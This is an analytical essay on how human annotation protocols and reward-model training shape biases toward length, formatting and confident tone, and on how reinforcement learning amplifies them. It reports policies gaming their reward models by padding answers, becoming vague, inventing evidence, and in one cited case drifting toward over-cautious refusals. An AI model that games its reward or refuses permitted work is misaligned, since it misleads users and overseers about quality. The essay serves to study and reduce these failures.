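Suppose a developer wants to know whether giving raters a search engine leads to a less biased reward model. A decisive test would have these features:

- The same pairs. Raters under both protocols judge the same answers, so neither protocol gets easier pairs.
- Random assignment. Chance decides which raters use which protocol, so neither gets the more careful or experienced people.
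- Identical training. The reward models start from the same base model and use the same settings. The researchers train each one several times, because scores vary a little between runs.
- Two kinds of test pairs. Counterfactual pairs measure how much reward a surface cue earns by itself. Pairs with a known correct answer measure whether the model still recognises quality.

Results from either kind of test pair can be misleading without the other. A reward model that scores answers at random has no average bias on counterfactual pairs but is useless. A model that gets better at spotting errors may pick more correct answers while still favoring long answers as much as before. Ordinary preference benchmarks can't replace these tests, because their labels may contain the bias that the protocol is meant to remove.

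The table applies these requirements to three comparisons from earlier sections and one by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Comparison | Same pairs | Random assignment of raters | Same base model | Separate test of length or tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ratings and comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference | Yes | No, the same people gave both | Yes | No |
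| Bansal and colleagues' ratings and comparisons | Yes | No, GPT-3.5 gave the labels | Yes | No |
| Three set-ups in Skywork-Reward-V2 | No, but similar subsets | No, the same people used all three | Yes | No |

The Skywork experiment comes closest, because it deliberately varied what human raters saw and which tools they could use.

### The Skywork protocol

The AI company Skywork collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets, then tried to separate the good labels from the bad. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the authors, checked part of the data. Their full protocol works like this:

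1. Language models write notes on each pair. The notes cover the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, and which qualities the user would want. They also include a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. For objective questions, language models check each answer separately and mark it correct or incorrect.
3. The rater reads the conversation, the answers and the notes.
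4. The rater checks the answers. Factual questions require a search engine, and for code the rater has a language model run the program. Raters may consult other language models but must make the final decision themselves.
5. The rater picks the better answer according to the guideline. If the rater can't decide, the team discards the pair.

Raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. A rater who spends ten seconds can't have searched for much, so some judgments must depend heavily on the automatic checks, and raters may rely on them too much.

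The guidelines carry the same risk as GPT-4o's criteria in *Omni-Reward*, because language models wrote them after seeing both answers. The models also saw which answer the original dataset had labelled as better, so a guideline may simply justify a label that the original rater based on length.

### What the ablation measured

An ablation tests parts of a method separately to see how much each contributes. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks, then added data that raters had checked in one of three ways:

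| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same raters worked under all three conditions, so the researchers gave them a different subset of pairs in each one to keep them from remembering earlier answers. The three subsets had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy. To check that no subset had better data to begin with, the researchers first trained a reward model on each. The models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

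The difference between subsets is larger than the 0.4-point gain from showing raters only the conversation and answers, so that gain could easily be due to chance. Adding notes and guidelines raised the score by another 0.7 points, which is barely larger than the difference between subsets. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

The check doesn't rule out every difference between the subsets. Before raters check them, two subsets can produce equally good reward models even though one contains more mistakes that raters can fix. Practice could also affect the results if raters used the full protocol last. It made a large difference in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

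The full protocol also made several changes at once. Raters gained a search engine, a way to run code, advice from language models and automatic checks. No group had search alone or the tools without the guidelines.

Some of the gain may not come directly from human labels. The researchers kept the rest of their pipeline the same, including a step in which language models label more pairs using similar human-labelled examples. In a separate comparison, human checking added 2.3 points and this extra labelling appears to have added another 0.9. The total is 3.2, which suggests that the figure for the full protocol includes both.

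Liu and colleagues report only an average score for each condition, so none of the scores isolates length or confidence bias. The average includes RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the correct answer despite differences in style, and PPE Preference, which tests agreement with Chatbot Arena votes. Those votes favour length and formatting, so a protocol that reduced these biases could raise the RM-Bench score and lower the PPE Preference score. The ablation is good evidence that the full protocol produces a better reward model overall, but it can't show that the model is less biased.

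### Reward models from different datasets

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models in the same way on dozens of existing datasets. They didn't present this as a test of annotation protocols, but several of the datasets come from protocols that earlier sections described:

| Training data | How people judged answers | RM-Bench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000 votes | Visitors gave one overall vote | 55.6 | 67.1 |
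| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | Visitors gave one overall vote | 58.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer | One contractor scored five attributes | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | At least three contractors scored five attributes | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Raters, including specialists, compared answers and could search the web | 70.4 | 65.5 |

The models trained on Arena votes predicted Arena votes best but did poorly on RM-Bench. This confirms that the two benchmarks measure different things, so an average of their scores can hide a change in bias.

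RM-Bench scores also rise with each version of HelpSteer. This is encouraging, since scores should rise if more careful protocols make reward models less sensitive to style. But the prompts and answers also changed between versions, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol. RM-Bench scores also depend on how well a model recognises errors when both answers have the same style, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less style bias.

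### Bias in current reward models

Skywork's finished models are a useful case because they combine careful labelling with strong benchmark results. The table shows how often they picked the correct answer on RM-Bench, depending on which answer had the more elaborate style. Skywork trained all the V2 models on the same 26 million pairs and the older model on 80,000.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
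|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Qwen 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |

The V2 models still do worse when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The drop from the first column to the last ranges from 10.5 to 33.3 points across models trained on the same labels, so the amount of bias must depend on the base model as well as the labels.

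The V2 Llama model's improvement over its predecessor may have little to do with style. A rough calculation assumes that an elaborate style adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score. With the first and last columns converted to log odds, half their sum estimates the advantage of being correct, and half their difference estimates the style bonus. The advantage of being correct rises from 0.42 in the older model to 2.67 in V2, while the style bonus rises from 0.45 to 0.81.

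On this estimate, style misleads the V2 model less because the model recognises correct answers much better, even though it gives style at least as much weight. The calculation is crude because it can't explain why the older model did best when the styles matched, and it measures both quantities relative to each model's own random errors. But it shows why a higher score on such pairs doesn't prove a smaller bias.

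*One Bias After Another* tests the effect of length more directly, using mathematics solutions. Each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution was either concise (about 171 words on average) or padded by a language model, and the incorrect solutions averaged 184 words.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise correct answers | Accuracy with padded correct answers |
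|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and its scores mostly tracked length. The newer models have the opposite problem, since they are more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one is padded.

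Rewriting may have introduced errors into some of the padded solutions, but those errors can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers removed a signal for length from the models' internal calculations, accuracy on padded answers rose to 81.4% for the Qwen 8B model and 75.5% for the Allen AI model. Accuracy on concise answers hardly changed.

The researchers attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they didn't train the same models on uncurated data for comparison. The effect also depends on the kind of answer. The Qwen 8B model penalises padded mathematics but favours elaborate answers on RM-Bench, so one number can't describe its length bias.

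All five models also penalised hedging. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers on four question sets, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 27.1 points for Skywork's Llama 8B model and only 9.4 for DeBERTa, so the stronger model was more biased here.

Skywork's Llama model also scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer at least 90% of the time on every set. On mathematics questions that the model got wrong, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time. It therefore penalises hedging even where its judgments are unreliable.

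One would expect this result from a protocol that helps raters check facts but doesn't change how they respond to tone. It doesn't prove that the raters caused the penalty, because language models and automatic filters produced most of the labels in Skywork's final dataset.

In September 2026, *BiasReducer* tested Skywork's Qwen 1.7B model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and the human vote conflict. The model agreed with the vote on only 22.9% of the pairs. This figure overstates the bias because the researchers selected votes that went against the usual preference for style, and the more elaborate answer may have been better in some of those pairs.

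### How a reward model can exaggerate its labels

A reward model can consistently favor longer answers even when raters prefer them only slightly. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise identical answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the longer answer 0.2 higher. Because the scores don't vary when the model is run again, the longer answer scores higher every time. The 0.2 gap correctly reflects the size of the raters' preference, but if we count only how often the longer answer scores higher, the rate is 100% instead of 55%.

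A reward model can also learn to reward a feature, such as an emphatic tone, because it tends to accompany accuracy. If expert answers contain more technical terms and fewer mistakes, the model may learn to reward jargon even where jargon makes an answer worse.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on counterfactual pairs of answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with about 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority preference with the preferences of four reward models trained on Skywork's older data.

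People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. But the models' preference for structured answers was about as strong as people's, and their preference for agreement was slightly weaker.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models tended to choose answers with these features, while people slightly tended to avoid them. The paper's description of the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's is misleading because it omits this difference in direction.

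The training labels help explain the result for jargon. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Yet people usually rejected jargon when a rewriter added it to an answer and changed little else. The reward models may have learned to reward jargon because it accompanied better answers. This doesn't explain the result for length, because the training labels were related to length in much the same way as the new raters' choices. Some of the reward models' preference for length may come from the base models.

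The experiment is a limited test of exaggeration because the people who judged the counterfactual pairs hadn't labelled the training data and the researchers didn't test confidence.

The study provides evidence about padding that studies of natural votes lack. When extra length was the main difference, people usually preferred the shorter version. They had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than a casual visitor to Chatbot Arena. If so, asking for reasons might improve a protocol, but the study had no comparison group that didn't give reasons.

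### How little biased data is enough

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to teach a reward model to prefer formatted answers. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair of answers that contained the format they were testing. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list or bold text, and always labelled the formatted answer as better.

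The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs, with ties counting as half.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Even 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs. The model trained without any bold text still preferred it slightly, so removing a cue from the data doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model.

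A dataset with 0.7% careless raters won't necessarily have the same problem. The added pairs were unusually effective because they differed only in formatting and the formatted answer was always preferred. The researchers had also removed every example that might have taught the model otherwise. In ordinary data, answers differ in substance too, and formatted answers sometimes lose. The percentages also measure how often the model scored the formatted answer higher, not by how much, so even a tiny bonus for formatting can produce a high figure.

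Ordinary labels can also produce a strong preference for lists. In a standard version of UltraFeedback, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of the others. If lists occurred independently in the two answers, the answer with a list would have won about 58% of the pairs in which only one had a list. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on a similar selection, without removing formatted answers, scored the answer with a list higher in 92.5% of matched pairs.

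This result also weakens the argument that rating attributes separately reduces format bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback has milder format biases because GPT-4 scored four qualities separately, including truthfulness and helpfulness, before the researchers averaged the scores. But the gap in list use between preferred and other answers was nearly as large as in Chatbot Arena votes (6.6 points compared with 7.2), and their own reward model still learned a strong preference for lists despite the separate scores.

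### When a protocol removes most of the bias

Suppose, as in the Rome example, a new protocol reduces the bonus that raters give a confident tone from 1.5 to 0.5. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, a developer who measures how often the confident version wins in counterfactual pairs will get 100% both before and after the change, and may conclude that the protocol failed.

Reducing the reward model's bonus for confidence is a real improvement because a smaller bonus overturns fewer correct judgments. If the quality advantage of correct answers is spread evenly between 0 and 3, a bonus of 1.5 makes the reward model prefer a confident wrong answer in half of the pairs where the correct one is hedged. A bonus of 0.5 does so in one sixth. Developers should therefore measure the average difference in reward as well as the number of wins. The remaining bonus still matters when a policy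 is trained against the reward model, because the policy can earn it on almost any prompt.

Where the remaining bias occurs also matters. If a protocol reduces bias on everyday questions but not on specialist ones, the reward model may learn to score confident answers higher on prompts where raters can't check whether the confidence is justified. Mixing new labels with an older, more biased dataset could cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even a small amount of consistent bias can have a large effect when nothing else in the data offsets it.

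Deleting every pair that contains the cue can reduce the bias, but it discards training data and can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists, the model's bias toward both nearly disappeared. But this removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Adding training examples in which the rejected answer has the cue seems more promising. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs where neither answer had a given cue, added the cue to the rejected answer and kept the original label. When the cue was length, fine-tuning on 1,000 such pairs reduced the reward models' preference for longer answers by 15.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 29.7. RewardBench scores barely changed.

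A similar correction for structure moved the models slightly further from human judgments, although the change was within the margin of error. The models' scores had favored structure about as much as people did, so there was little bias to remove. A protocol should have raters judge some counterfactual pairs before the developer decides how strongly to discourage a cue, so that the correction doesn't create a bias in the opposite direction.

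## What happens when a model is trained against the corrected reward

Developers usually test a reward model on existing answers, but during reinforcement learning the policy writes new ones. Some score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Training reinforces both equally, so a bias that barely affects the reward model's test score can end up shaping most of what the policy writes.

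### How training enlarges a small bias

The Greek letter β stands for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting point. If training continued until the policy struck the best possible balance between reward and drift, any two answers to the same prompt would follow this rule:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in reward / β)

In the Rome example, a better protocol cut the bonus for a confident tone from 1.5 to 0.5. Suppose the policy starts out writing the confident and hedged versions of a correct answer equally often. The table shows how often it would write the confident version after training.

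| β | Bonus of 1.5 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

When β is 1, the policy uses the confident version exactly as often as the raters preferred it. With a lower β, the penalty is weaker and the policy uses the confident version almost every time, even under the better protocol. The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used a β of only 0.02, but real training runs stop well before they reach this limit.

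Training enlarges differences in quality in the same way, so the better protocol still helps when some answers are sufficiently better than others. But even a small reward bonus for confidence determines the tone the model learns when the answers are equally good.

### Early evidence on length and lists

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They used human judgments from WebGPT, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

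| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's labels had the weakest bias toward longer answers, but its policy's answers lengthened the most. The size of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of its effect after training.

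The last row compares the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the two sets of answers barely overlapped in length. In a run with a stronger drift penalty, the sets overlapped more and the figure was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Even if the judges also like long answers, that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged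 repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description.

Training can make a policy use more formatting even when the labels show no preference for it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on dialogue preferences in which lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred answers and the rejected ones. After training, roughly half the policy's answers contained lists. A developer who compared the preferred and rejected answers would have found no difference in list use to correct. In a second task, summarising Reddit posts, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries.

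The researchers tried to prevent this by averaging the scores of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model. Averaging improved the results overall because it cancelled errors that only some of the models made. But responses still grew longer and used more lists, because all five models overrated these features. Majority voting among raters likewise can't remove a bias that most of them share.

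### Removing one bonus out of two

If the reward for length is removed, a policy can still earn other bonuses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reward model adds up an answer's quality, a bonus for length and a bonus for confidence, and the policy can choose among three answers.

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Full reward | Without length bonus | Without either bonus |
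|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The full reward leads the policy to B, a long answer of middling quality. Without the length bonus, the policy moves to C, which is short, confident and worse than B. It reaches A, the best answer, only when the confidence bonus is removed too.

Removing the length bonus did correct one mistake, since B no longer outscores A. But B's length had also kept C from winning.

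### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against Skywork's V2 Llama 8B reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was:

reward = reward model's score − penalty × number of tokens / 100

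The experiment tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps at each level. To measure confidence, the model answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
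| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with no penalty, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4 points. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them. At a penalty of 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be clear with four runs.

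The proposed explanation is that hedging adds words and that reward models, including Skywork's, tend to give hedged answers lower scores. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is roughly ten tokens, so the strongest length penalty deducts about 0.8 points for it, on top of anything the reward model deducts for sounding unsure.

The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence that the policy replaced length with confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. A model that got worse at trivia and kept stating about 80% confidence would produce much the same gap. A stated probability is also different from an assertive tone, and the researchers didn't count hedges. They acknowledge that they didn't test directly whether the policy came to rely more on confidence for its reward, or whether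 it refused more questions.

The experiment also used only one set of prompts, one reward model and one small policy. Results varied between runs, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the strongest penalty was 29% to 52%.

Other reward models may push a policy toward different behavior. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty with a different reward model and found that the policy drifted toward over-cautious refusals. They showed this with examples and did not measure how much of the drift the penalty caused.

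### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

A correction can turn out in several ways once a policy trains against it:

| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | The correction succeeded | It helped, but with a side effect |
| Quality falls | It went too far | The bias moved elsewhere |

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always tell these outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

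The three-answer example shows why. Suppose the test set contains only A and B. The reward model wrongly scores B above A before the correction and scores A above B after it, so the correction passes the test. Suppose we then train two policies against the corrected reward. The first starts from a model that never writes answers like C, so it learns to write A, and quality rises from 3 to 5. The second starts from a model that often writes answers like C, so it learns to write C, and quality falls from 3 to 2. The test result is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the policy.

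Adding C to the test set doesn't solve the problem, because the test would then give a warning in both cases, even though the first policy is fine. The actual proof uses four starting models, which end up in the four cells of the table while every score on the fixed test set stays the same.

Fixed tests are still useful for rejecting bad reward models, but they can't confirm that a particular bias is gone. The paper cites an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. Their accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.61 with policy performance after reinforcement learning, and at 0.75 with performance when the reward model only picked the best of several answers.

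The length correction by Huang and colleagues raised RewardBench accuracy, but it can appear to remove a length bias that remains among answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested the correction on five reward models, each of which picked a favourite from 64 answers that a small language model wrote to each prompt. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model compares when picking a favourite, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. With Allen AI's reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most of the other changes in quality were small, and some were improvements.

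The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, including Huang and colleagues' correction, the evidence comes from the reviewers' own tests.
- In 12 others, the trained or selected answers improved, but nobody measured enough other biases to show that none had grown.
- The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

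None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers. That is a gap in the evidence, not a sign that the methods failed.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, are among the 12. They trained a large reward model together with a much smaller one, whose input they scrambled so that it would learn simple patterns such as length. They then discarded the small model and trained the policy against the large one. According to the review, human judges preferred this policy to an ordinary one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. This is a good result, but the policy may also have become more confident.

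The 13 include HelpSteer, the review's clearest example of a changed annotation protocol. HelpSteer compared policies trained by different methods, so its results don't show what effect the attribute ratings had.

### Which protocols are more exposed

The length penalty experiment changed the reward but not the annotation protocol or the raters' judgments, so its relevance to protocols is an inference.

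Singhal and colleagues came somewhat closer by balancing lengths in the training data, the correction that Bu and colleagues later tested. The results varied widely:

- On Stack Exchange, the correlation between reward and length nearly vanished. Answers became shorter than before training, and the automated judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time.
- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), and the new policy won only 44% of comparisons.
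- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and policy training apparently failed.

Protocols that target one surface cue are probably the most likely to replace one bias with another. Examples include telling raters to ignore length, matching pairs of answers for length, and giving verbosity scores a negative weight. If they work, they remove one bonus and leave the others in place, which is how C won.

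Protocols that make mistakes easier to see, such as fact-checking aids and error marking, instead give quality more weight. The table applies both approaches to the three answers.

| Change to the reward | A | B | C | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| No length bonus | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Quality counts double | 12 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Quality counts triple | 17 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
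| Quality counts double, no length bonus | 11 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

When quality counts for more and the bonuses stay the same, only a better answer can overtake the one with the highest reward. The policy may keep its current answer, as it does when quality counts double, but it can't switch to a worse one, as it could if a single bonus were removed. Combining the extra weight on quality with the removal of a bonus gets the policy to A with a smaller improvement in the raters' ability to spot errors, which is a good reason to use the two kinds of protocol together.

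This advantage depends on raters being able to check every aspect of quality that matters. In a third experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source article, using an automated checker instead of human ratings. The policy's summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If raters only look for errors, a policy could become vague in the same way, so raters should also look for what is missing. But checking only whether content is present can reward padding, as rubrics made mostly of presence criteria did. When raters can't check a claim at all, a policy may learn to invent evidence, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study.

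Developers who want to target verbosity could reduce the risk by telling raters that a hedge isn't padding when the evidence is uncertain. This seems sensible but is untested.

### Checks on the trained policy

To test a new protocol, a developer can train one reward model on the old labels and another on the new ones, then train a policy against each from the same starting model. A cheaper version is to have each reward model pick the best of many answers. Several checks on the resulting answers follow from the evidence above:

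- Measure length, confidence and accuracy together. A rise in confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it, and a fall in length is no improvement if accuracy falls too. Confidence should include both stated probabilities and hedging in ordinary prose. It is also worth counting refusals, lists and agreement with users' mistakes.
- Include open questions with known answers, since multiple-choice accuracy didn't change in the length penalty experiment.
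- Use judges who don't follow the new protocol. Judges who do may share its blind spots.
- Repeat the test with at least two different starting models and several runs of each.
- Compare how widely the two reward models' scores are spread. Doubling every difference in reward has the same effect as halving β. If raters agree more under the new protocol, the reward model may learn larger differences, and the policy will then move further from its starting point even if the bias is no smaller. The developer can adjust β so that both policies drift about equally far.

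Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a developer can count a cue only after somebody has noticed it. Eisenstein and colleagues identified the changes in their policies by hand before measuring them.
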